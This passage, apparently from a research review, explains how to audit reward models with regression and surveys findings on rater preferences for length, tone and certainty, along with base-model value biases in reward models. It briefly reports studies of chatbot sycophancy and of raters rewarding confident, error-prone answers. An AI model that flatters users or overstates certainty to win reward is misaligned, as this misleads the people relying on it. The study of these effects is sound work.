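A reward model may appear to reward one feature only because that feature correlates with another that it does reward. In a second invented example, a reward model rewards length but not positive tone. All the variables have a standard deviation of one, length has a coefficient of 0.5, and tone and length correlate at 0.6. A response that is one standard deviation more positive is then, on average, 0.6 standard deviations longer, so a linear regression of reward on tone alone gives tone a coefficient of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. When length is added as a control, the coefficient for tone falls to zero and the coefficient for length is 0.5.

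*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, analyzes votes from the group's website Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. It regresses the votes on differences in length and formatting, with a constant for each language model. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two values, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger gap than 520 against 500. With formatting features alone, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length to the regression reduced this to 0.031, while length itself had a coefficient of 0.249. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, or for something that comes with them.

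Tone kept more of its estimated effect when other features were controlled for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis in April 2025 with tone labels from a language model. The coefficient for a "very positive" tone was 0.042 when the regression included only tone and emoji counts, and 0.029 when it also included length and formatting.

An auditor can control only for confounders they have measured. In an example from LMSYS, a worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A regression without a measure of the explanation's quality attributes the improvement to length. Movva and colleagues do not claim that their features cause raters' choices, but they note that a model can learn a feature from preference data whether or not it is causal. A correlation in the raters' choices can therefore be a useful warning about the reward model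 even when the feature did not cause those choices.

Adding a control also changes what a coefficient measures. If examples make a response longer, a regression that controls for length measures how much raters like examples in responses of equal length, leaving out any benefit examples bring by adding length. An auditor can report the effect with or without that benefit, but should state which one the coefficient measures.

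Poorly measured controls are a subtler problem, and an important one because many text features only loosely match the qualities they stand for. In the tone example, suppose the reward model rewards thoroughness instead of length, and half the variance in the auditor's measure of thoroughness is noise. The regression then removes only part of the confounding and gives tone a coefficient of about 0.18, although its true effect is still zero. With 10,000 responses, the standard error would be about 0.01, so the false effect would appear highly significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that this mistake can produce false positive rates close to 100%, and that large samples make it worse. They also found that moderately reliable measures did more harm than very unreliable ones. *Adjusting for covariates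 representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, a later reply, allowed the reliability of the two measurements to differ and found that this pattern was an artefact. The practical advice is therefore to measure the confounders as well as possible.

### When features overlap too much

Regression separates two features by using the responses in which they part ways, such as long responses with a flat tone. If there are few of these, the estimates become unstable. The variance inflation factor measures the problem:

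VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict. Tone and length, correlated at 0.6, have an R² of 0.36 and a VIF of 1.56, which widens the margin of error by the square root of that, 1.25. At a correlation of 0.95, the VIF is about 10 and the margin of error more than triples. Revel and colleagues followed a common rule and removed features with a VIF above 5.

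If an auditor drops "number of list items" because it overlaps with "number of headings", the coefficient for headings will also include any effect that lists have on the reward. Combining the two into one formatting feature is often more accurate.

### Separating a pattern from luck

An auditor who tests 90 dictionary categories at the usual 5% threshold should expect four or five "significant" results even if none of the categories is related to the reward. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00056 here. Revel and colleagues applied this correction to their features, while Chen and colleagues used the Holm correction for several sets of tests. For 90 tests, Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/90, the next with 0.05/89 and so on, stopping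 at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and misses fewer real effects. Neither correction addresses confounding, because a confounded effect is a real pattern attributed to the wrong feature.

Repeated judgements by the same person can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten raters each judge 100 pairs, and six of them always choose the longer response while four always choose the shorter. The longer response wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, or 60%. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points, and the preference for length would be clear. But the data come from only ten people, so the margin for raters in general is about 30 points. Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each rater's choices as one group. Chen and colleagues clustered the PRISM ratings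 by participant, which gave 1,396 groups. An audit of a reward model has no raters to group by, so the natural cluster is the prompt.

Auditors can also test the regression on held-out data, meaning data not used to fit it. A regression with many features can fit chance patterns in its sample that don't help predict new choices. Chen and colleagues' linear model correctly ordered 65.8% of response pairs for held-out participants, but its inputs also included which language model wrote each response. In later conversation turns, where both responses came from the same language model, the coefficients predicted the preferred response in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

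These figures should be judged against a realistic ceiling, since raters disagree and no method could predict every choice. To estimate one, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the same data. They compared the two using AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn pair won by the first response gets a higher prediction than one won by the second. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over seven datasets, their readable features reached 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

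It is also informative when text features fail to predict which response was chosen. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, checks whether style alone gives away the chosen response. The paper reports two classifiers, one trained on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other on counts such as sentence length and punctuation. Neither could reliably distinguish chosen from rejected responses in held-out data. A reward model therefore cannot do well on this test through those features alone, but it may still reward them in data where style and quality are correlated.

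### What the data cannot show

If both responses in every pair are equally certain, the difference in the certainty feature is always zero. Any coefficient multiplied by zero is zero, so a coefficient of 5 fits the choices exactly as well as one of −5. Even if the raters care a great deal about certainty, we can't tell that from these data.

Movva and colleagues call the features that differ within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences", and the features that predict raters' choices its "expressed preferences". What is measurable depends on how the responses were generated. PRISM's responses come from many language models and differ in tone, style and willingness to answer. In a second dataset, Community Alignment, raters received the same instructions, but a single language model wrote four answers with diverse values. These responses differ more in topic and less in style, so the dataset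 is poorly suited to studying a preference for a formal tone.

Rare variation in a feature is nearly as limiting. If only 100 of 10,000 pairs differ on a yes-or-no feature, the other 9,900 contribute nothing to estimating its coefficient, and the margin of error is about 0.4. A true coefficient of 0.3 would usually go undetected, so finding no significant effect would be weak evidence that the feature has none. Chen and colleagues had planned to require that each feature vary in 80% of conversations, but they found this unsuitable for rare phrases and instead required variation in at least 1,000 conversations.

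A coefficient is also an average over the prompts in the dataset. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that the likely reason was that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked, so it would be wrong to conclude that raters dislike sustainability. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to give lower scores to responses that emphasize sustainability, even when it is relevant.

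The same caution applies to feature values outside the range in the data. PRISM capped the length of responses, and 12.9% of those that Chen and colleagues analysed stop in mid-sentence. The length coefficient estimated from PRISM therefore describes differences among short texts, and an auditor cannot use it to predict whether raters would prefer 600 words to 300. Training can push a language model to write responses that long. An auditor can test a reward model on longer texts, since it will score texts of any length, but would have to collect new choices to learn what human raters prefer.

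## What do human raters reward?

Since 2023, researchers have fitted regressions like these to several large collections of human judgements. In most of these collections, raters favour longer answers. There is less evidence on tone and certainty, and it is more mixed. There is almost no evidence on agency.

### An early audit of agreement

One of the first of these audits concerned sycophancy, chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters' choices encouraged it. They used 15,000 preference pairs from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, then used logistic regression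 to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen.

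The 71.3% accuracy is high partly because of the labels. A language model that labels which of two responses is more truthful is already making part of the rater's judgment, so this accuracy is not a fair benchmark for word counts and dictionaries.

Agreeing with users is also often appropriate, since they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. These gaps are unadjusted, so they may partly reflect response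 length or other features that accompany agreement.

Raters' preferences differed most between the datasets when users made invalid moral claims. Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter. Arena voters pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values and may lead people to judge more carefully. An auditor therefore can't assume that one group's preferences hold in another.

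### Ratings in PRISM

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 analysis of PRISM used only features computed from the text. PRISM's 1,396 participants each held up to seven conversations, some on any subject and others about their values or a controversial topic. They rated the answers to their opening prompt on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest- and lowest-rated answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart.

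Each coefficient below comes from their fixed-effects regression and gives the change in rating when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the other eleven stay the same.

| Text feature | Rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Absence of defects | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.83 |
| Viewpoint phrases | 0.65 |
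| Positive sentiment | 0.19 |
| Validation phrases ("great question", "you are right") | 0.09 |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 |
| Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | −0.51 |
| Refusal phrases ("as an AI", "I cannot provide") | −2.14 |

Length has the largest coefficient, equal to about a tenth of the typical gap between best and worst. This is striking because PRISM's designers had instructed the language models to keep every response under 50 words, partly so that length would not confound the ratings, according to the follow-up experiment *PRISM-X* (2026). The models complied only loosely, and the remaining differences in length were large enough to matter. In answers this short, an extra sentence may often contain the useful detail.

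The twelve features leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Within a conversation, the language model and screen position account for 19.5% of the variance. Adding only the seven features designed to match qualities in PRISM's opening survey raises this to 22.6%. Adding only the five absent from the survey (length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, validation and refusal) raises it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raises it to 25.6%.

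About three quarters of the variance is therefore unexplained. This includes the effects of anything the features miss, such as whether the answer was correct, and the raters' inconsistency. The 6.1 points that the features add may also understate their importance. If one language model usually writes long answers and raters like it for that reason, the regression attributes the effect to the model's constant instead of to length.

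In later turns, where both answers came from the same language model, the length coefficient was still positive, at 1.84, so raters were not simply favouring models that write long answers. But it was only a third as large as in the opening turn. Part of the opening-turn coefficient may reflect other strengths of longer answers that differ less between two answers from the same model.

The coefficients also varied with topic and prompt length. The coefficient on length was 1.68 points higher when the topic was controversial than when participants could talk about anything, and it rose by 1.38 points with each standard deviation of prompt length. The penalty for refusal phrases was 1.18 points smaller on controversial topics, where people may be more willing to accept that a chatbot won't take sides.

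Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants consistently prefer shorter answers. Six conversations per person are too few to identify those participants, since estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations were almost uncorrelated.

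### What people say they value

PRISM can be used to test whether auditors could save effort by asking raters what they want, because participants filled in a survey before talking to any chatbot. They rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100, and the averages were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 81 for safety. The survey had no question about length.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to the text feature designed to measure it. For helpfulness, that feature was similarity to the prompt, and its average coefficient was 3.69. The estimate was 0.69 points higher, or about 4.4, for participants whose priority on helpfulness, relative to their other priorities, was one standard deviation higher. Averaged over all seven qualities, the increase was only 0.09 points (95% confidence interval −0.08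 to 0.25), so stated priorities had essentially no connection with the weights on the text features.

This could mean that people don't know what they want, or that the text features measure it poorly. The second explanation is plausible, since most of these features are only weakly related to the impressions they are meant to measure. So the researchers replaced each feature with a profile of the language model that wrote the response, based on how other participants had perceived that model. They then tested whether people who prioritized factual accuracy gave higher ratings to models whose answers others had found factual.

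When Chen and colleagues fitted the two kinds of measure separately, the average increase was 0.93 points for the profiles and 0.08 for the text features. When they paired each priority with the profile for the wrong quality, such as factual accuracy with creativity, the profiles' average fell to −0.06. People's stated priorities were therefore related to their ratings in a specific way that the text features had failed to pick up.

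Better measurement may explain much of the difference between 0.93 and 0.08, because a profile averages many people's impressions, which removes noise that remains in a word count from a single short answer. The comparison is also limited because the profiles describe only responses that participants had chosen and are highly correlated with one another across models.

Participants' requests in written feedback predicted how much weight they gave length better than their relative priorities from the survey, which did not detectably predict it. A participant who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations gave length about 3 points less weight, compared with the average of 5.56. The association was weaker but still held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so participants were not merely explaining ratings they had already given.

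Participants also rated how much each of the seven qualities had contributed to their choice. These explanations closely matched how factual or helpful the chosen answer had seemed, but were only weakly related to its measured features. A person who says "I chose this because it was informative" may be reporting a real impression without knowing that the answer's length helped create it.

Surveying raters about their priorities may not show which qualities their choices will teach a reward model to reward. PRISM's participants said they cared most about helpfulness and accuracy, but the strongest predictor of their ratings was a property that the survey had left out. A survey can still help if it asks about concrete properties, such as whether answers should be shorter, and if the auditor checks the replies against actual choices. Even then, the replies may add little to predictions of any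 one person's choices. Participants' written requests improved the accuracy of predicting held-out rankings by 0.13 percentage points, and their survey priorities gave no detectable improvement.

### Length

On average, raters reward length. The best-known evidence before the PRISM analysis came from Chatbot Arena. Its leaderboard had placed small models such as GPT-4o-mini surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low, and LMSYS suspected that visitors were voting for presentation. In August 2024 it introduced "style control", a regression that includes response length and gives it a coefficient of 0.249. If that is the effect of one standard deviation, a length advantage of that size raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%.

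Raters' preferences for length and formatting were strong enough to change the ranking of models. After LMSYS adjusted for both, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini to 15th.

Newer and much longer answers show the same pattern. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users compared responses from models such as GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 during ordinary conversations. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These win rates don't control for other differences between the responses, but length also had a positive effect in Scale AI's regression, which controlled for formatting and loading time.

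In the same regression, users preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a wait with careful thought, but allows that some unmeasured difference could be responsible. Loading time isn't in the text, so an auditor who has only the responses and the users' choices would miss it, and might attribute its effect to length, because longer responses usually take longer to load.

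In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. But *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people in a dataset of academic advice tended to favour concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, favoured longer, more formal ones. Someone who asks colleagues for advice may want a quick opinion more than a thorough answer.

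None of these results shows that raters would reward the same content stretched over more words.

### Tone

The results for a positive tone differ between PRISM and Chatbot Arena. In PRISM, positive sentiment added 0.19 rating points and validation phrases added 0.09, both close to zero. In Arena votes, LMArena found a small preference for warmth, with coefficients of 0.029 for a "very positive" tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. The coefficient for length was much larger, at 0.238.

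The effect of tone looks larger in the win rates because they also reflect other features that vary with tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. LMArena thinks this is probably due to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted.

Chen and colleagues and LMArena may disagree partly because they measured tone differently. Chen and colleagues used VADER, a word-based program that can score a kind answer about bereavement as negative. LMArena told its labeller, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge only the chatbot's manner and ignore how cheerful or grim the subject was. If VADER often misreads tone in short answers, a modest preference among raters could almost disappear from the results.

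People may also want warmth in some conversations and find it irritating in others. Chen and colleagues estimated how much the weight on each feature varied between conversations. Positive sentiment had an average effect near zero, but its weight had a standard deviation of 0.14, not far below the 0.17 for length. They found no clear sign of stable differences between people. This would fit the same person rewarding a cheerful answer about holiday plans and marking one down in a discussion of a war.

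In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, 51 participants compared chatbot replies at three levels of emotional intensity across twelve everyday scenarios. They often valued deep empathy but preferred a more moderate reply in some situations. An auditor who finds no average effect of tone should therefore check whether effects in different kinds of conversation cancel out.

### Certainty

The main evidence that raters reward certainty comes from an experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, such as to be authoritative and persuasive or to be cautious and uncertain. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the texts' quality, marked their errors and judged how assertive they were.

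The cautious texts received the lowest quality ratings, and the assertive texts scored slightly above those written without a special instruction. Across all texts, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise quality ratings, or good answers may simply seem more assertive.

The researchers also checked a sample of texts themselves and found that crowdworkers had overlooked more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer errors in the cautious texts than in those written without a special instruction, but the crowdworkers counted more. A reward model trained on such judgements could learn to penalize hedging even when the hedged answer is more accurate.

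The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of certainty. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, which is probably why they contained fewer errors, and raters penalize short answers for reasons unrelated to certainty. Instructing the model to write as if it did not know the subject could also make its answers worse as well as less confident.

Later work mostly concerns related features. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the preferences of people and 32 language models, and found that people clearly disliked responses in which a model admitted its limits. PRISM's participants likewise rated responses with refusal phrases 2.14 points lower, while caution phrases made no difference. Earlier in their project, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores more than any other fault they measured,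 including factual errors.

Raters may treat hedging differently from refusal, though. In Zheng, Hu and colleagues' *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants judged several ways of handling questionable requests. Replies that gave general information without usable detail, and didn't explicitly refuse, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat "I can't answer that". These replies gave participants little of what they had asked for but sounded cooperative. Penalties for refusal phrases therefore don't show that raters would penalize "perhaps" or "I'm not sure" in an otherwise complete answer.

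Raters probably reward a confident manner, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment with models from 2023. None of these studies estimated how hedges and boosters affect raters' choices when length is held constant. An auditor would need that estimate to compare raters with a reward model.

### Agency

No one appears to have published an estimate of whether raters generally reward words of agency or responses that present people as acting for themselves. None of the twelve features in the PRISM analysis measures either one, and the Arena regressions omit both.

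The closest study, *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025), examined how people's backgrounds and empathy shape their preferences among chatbot responses on subjective matters such as moral questions. It tested linguistic features including agency and emotional tone, and found that power verbs and tentative phrasing helped to predict where demographic groups differed in their preferences. This is evidence that some groups respond to such language differently from others, but it doesn't show whether raters as a whole favour it. If one group likes forceful verbs and another dislikes them, the average effect could be positive, negative or zero, depending on how many raters come from each group.

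An auditor could start to fill the gap with public data by scoring the PRISM responses with the Big Two dictionary and adding the agency and communion scores to the existing regression. Testing grammatical agency would need a separate label.

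## Do reward models favour some values over others, word by word?

Researchers have tested whether reward models favour words of agency, but nobody has measured whether human raters generally do. Even with the same preference data, the results depend partly on the base model, which is the language model that developers turn into a reward model.

### Scoring every possible answer

Christian and colleagues (2025) used a method they call exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer. Their question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. Scores from different models are not comparable, so they compared token ranks instead.

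Two of the models came from one developer, who trained them on the same preference data but built one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based one to "freedom". This contrast isn't typical, since a form of "love" came first in eight of the ten models, including four of the six built on Llama.

Christian and colleagues then matched the tokens to a dictionary that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Positive words scored higher, as one would expect from the question. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, so going from a pleasant word to a wonderful one changed the score more than going from a terrible word to an unpleasant one.

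When the question asked for "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher, and on average the asymmetry flipped, so that the slope was steeper among negative words. Only five of the ten models showed the flip individually. The researchers suggest that developers may be making reward models less sensitive to harmful text by asking raters which response is better instead of which is worse. This is still a hypothesis, because they did not train a reward model on judgements of which response is worse. Some evasive answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions.

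Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones with the same sentiment, in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". How common a word is doesn't affect whether it is a good answer, so Christian and colleagues suspect that the base model's tendency to predict common words carries over into the reward.

The human rankings came from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items from Wikipedia. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation was 0.29 between a model and the users, and 0.55 between two models. Users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" came about 203rd among users and 6,591st among the models. This may be because training against harmful content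 has taught reward models to give low scores to any mention of groups that such content often targets. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures beside the items, so some of the disagreement may not reflect a fault in the reward models.

### How much of the difference comes from the base model?

Christian and colleagues reported in 2026 that the choice of base model accounted for just over a quarter of the variance in how the ten models ranked tokens (R² = 0.27). They calculated the correlation between the two models' rankings in each of the 45 possible pairs, then used a regression to test how well sharing a base model predicted those correlations.

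This figure does not isolate the effect of the base model. In the 2025 analysis, the models' positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, accounted for almost all the variance that base model, developer and size each explained on their own. The best-fitting regression still included the base model, with a small coefficient. These explanations are hard to separate with ten models. Three of the four Gemma-based models were also the three largest and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th.

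### Agency, communion and moral words

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues moved from single examples to categories of words. They wrote 54 versions of the question, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst, by varying the adjective, the ending ("ever", "of all time") and the request for a one-word answer. Ten reward models scored the words from the Big Two and Moral Foundations dictionaries as answers. They compared the median rank of each category, so a few words with extreme ranks could not determine the result.

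When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ranks follow bell curves, a random rank from the family that favours a category will be higher than a random rank from the other family about 61% of the time.

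Llama-based models favour agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.67 and 2.33 respectively, while Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The sample is also smaller than 54 questions might suggest, because the questions are close paraphrases and the comparison is between four models and six, several of them from the same developers.

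The results for moral words were less consistent. The table shows which family ranked each category higher.

| Word category | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No significant difference |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

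A reversal helps distinguish a preference for a value from a preference for the words themselves. If Gemma-based models valued loyalty more, they should rank loyalty words higher when asked for the best thing and lower when asked for the worst. They ranked them higher both times, which could happen if they give such words higher scores whatever the question. Of the five moral categories, only care reversed. The evidence for a difference in values is therefore stronger for agency, communion and care than for the other four moral categories.

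### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models get these preferences from their base models, the base models should show them too. A language model outputs probabilities instead of rewards, so Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by their probability as answers to the same questions, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words in Gemma, and this reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. They found the same pattern in versions of both models that had only been pretrained. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from large collections of documents.

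The researchers also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Training against a reward model ideally multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/τ), so the score r follows from the old and new probabilities:

r = τ × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

An auditor can put any two language models into this formula, such as Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one. The result is an implicit reward, the score that would turn Gemma into Llama if Gemma were trained on it. Nobody produced Llama this way, so the implicit reward describes how the models differ but doesn't explain how the difference arose.

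The raw log ratio has a practical flaw, which an invented example shows. Suppose "Freedom" has a probability of 1% in Gemma and 30% in Llama. Its log ratio is ln(30), or 3.4. A scrap of computer code might have a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama. Neither model would realistically give it as an answer, but its log ratio is 13.8, so it would rank far above "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

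weighted score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability in Gemma and q the probability in Llama. "Freedom" now scores 0.53 and the scrap of code 0.000007.

To check the weighting, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared eight formulas for detecting the change. The weighted score recovered all ten words. A close variant did equally well, but the researchers preferred the weighted score because it uses an average, so swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score. The test was fairly easy, since training had made those ten words the model's standard answers.

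In a comparison of the original Gemma and Llama models on "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among 85,517 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

However, implicit rewards may not behave like ordinary reward models. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that reward models that calculate a score from a language model's probabilities rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens than those with a separate output layer for the score. A log ratio could therefore exaggerate the importance of particular words.

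### Does preference data remove the difference?

The most direct evidence of inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They built one on Llama 3.2 3B and one on Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference pairs and settings, and repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference in agency and communion ranks started at its widest, narrowed over the first four measurements and then levelled off without closing. It narrowed from both sides, as agency words such as "choice" rose and communion words such as "neighbors" fell in the Gemma-based model's ranking, while "families" rose and "accuracy" fell in the Llama-based model's.

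The researchers then varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the difference between Gemma and Llama, and the choice between two datasets mattered little. They concluded that mitigating the difference took about 100,000 pairs or more.

That number is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the other two after training on 106,000 pairs. Two models from another developer, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, also still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may preserve its preferences as well.

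These training results come from a single question, with one trained model for each combination of base model and data, so they don't show how much the difference would vary between training runs. The experiment shows that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. However, the base models had already gone through instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, so the experiment can't separate the influence of pretraining from that of instruction tuning.

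Instruction tuning can strongly influence the values a model expresses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took in free-form answers to 550 questions adapted from PRISM. In one Llama model, instruction tuning on one dataset raised the average probability of a neutral position on immigration by 38 percentage points. Tuning the same model on another dataset barely changed that probability and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

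Later training on preference pairs usually changed the models' positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard datasets, in which the chosen and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. When they built pairs that deliberately contrasted in values, training could shift the models' positions. The same explanation may apply to reward models. If both responses in a pair contain the same number of words about agency, the rater's choice provides little signal for changing how the reward model scores such words.

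### Do one-word preferences carry over to full responses?

The question of what is "the greatest thing ever" has no correct answer, so a reward model's ranking of values can show clearly in its scores. In a response about a tax form, accuracy and completeness would probably matter far more, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" might have no visible effect. But language models train against a reward model over many responses, and even a slight preference could add up if it applied to all of them.

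Christian and colleagues give two reasons to expect the result to carry over. It held across 54 wordings of the question, and the 2025 study had found similar patterns in longer answers. The researchers built those answers by repeatedly swapping tokens in a string to raise its score, using the model's gradients to estimate the effect of each swap. One high-scoring result praised "authentic Love" and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

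This evidence only weakly supports a difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models in ordinary responses. The reworded prompts all still ask for one word. The searches for longer answers centred on one Gemma-based model and did not formally compare it with a Llama-based one. Many of the strings they found are ungrammatical. Neither study trained a language model against the reward models to see whether its answers changed.

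*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) suggests that language models' short answers are an uncertain guide to their longer ones. Parikh asked 105 models to name things in 96 categories, first in one word and then without a length limit. The most popular answers mostly stayed the same. "Oak" made up 94% of one-word answers for trees and led 95% of free replies. But when Parikh ranked the models by how unusual their answers were in each format, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.58. This correlation is more relevant to the agency result than the stability of the popular answers, because that result concerns differences between models.

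In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five language models 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They estimated each model's priorities among 301 values twice, once from the action it chose in a short answer and once from the order of its arguments in a long one. The two sets of priorities were only weakly correlated. Part of the mismatch may arise because choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. Priorities estimated from long answers with different numbers of arguments also agreed only weakly with each other.

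The direction of a preference may change with the task too. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models (2025)*, Qwen and Llama models chose how to tell someone what a speaker thought of their cake or poem. The effect of the base model persisted through preference training, much as it did in the reward models. But Qwen generally gave less weight than Llama to making the listener feel good, even though the Qwen-based reward model had favoured words of communion. Kind feedback is different from words about relationships, and the Qwen models also differed in size. Still, an auditor could not safely have predicted one result from the other.

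There is some evidence that reward models also differ in how they score answers longer than single words. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the answer options in opinion surveys and compared the scores with the views of 60 demographic groups. The match with people's opinions depended mainly on the reward model, but the models were fairly consistent in which groups they matched best. However, survey options are still short, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data.

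A direct test would have a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, both trained on the same pairs, score thousands of ordinary full responses. An auditor would put the two sets of scores on a common scale, subtract the Gemma-based score from the Llama-based one, and regress the difference on agency and communion words, with length held constant and a fixed effect for each prompt. If the one-word result carries over, the coefficient should be positive for agency and negative for communion. None of these studies ran this test, but Christian and colleagues have released the reward models they trained, so other researchers could run it without training new ones.

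## How much of a reward model's behaviour can a list of text features explain?

A regression coefficient shows how the score changes with one feature. It doesn't show how much of the reward model's behaviour the whole list of features accounts for. The usual measure of that is R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

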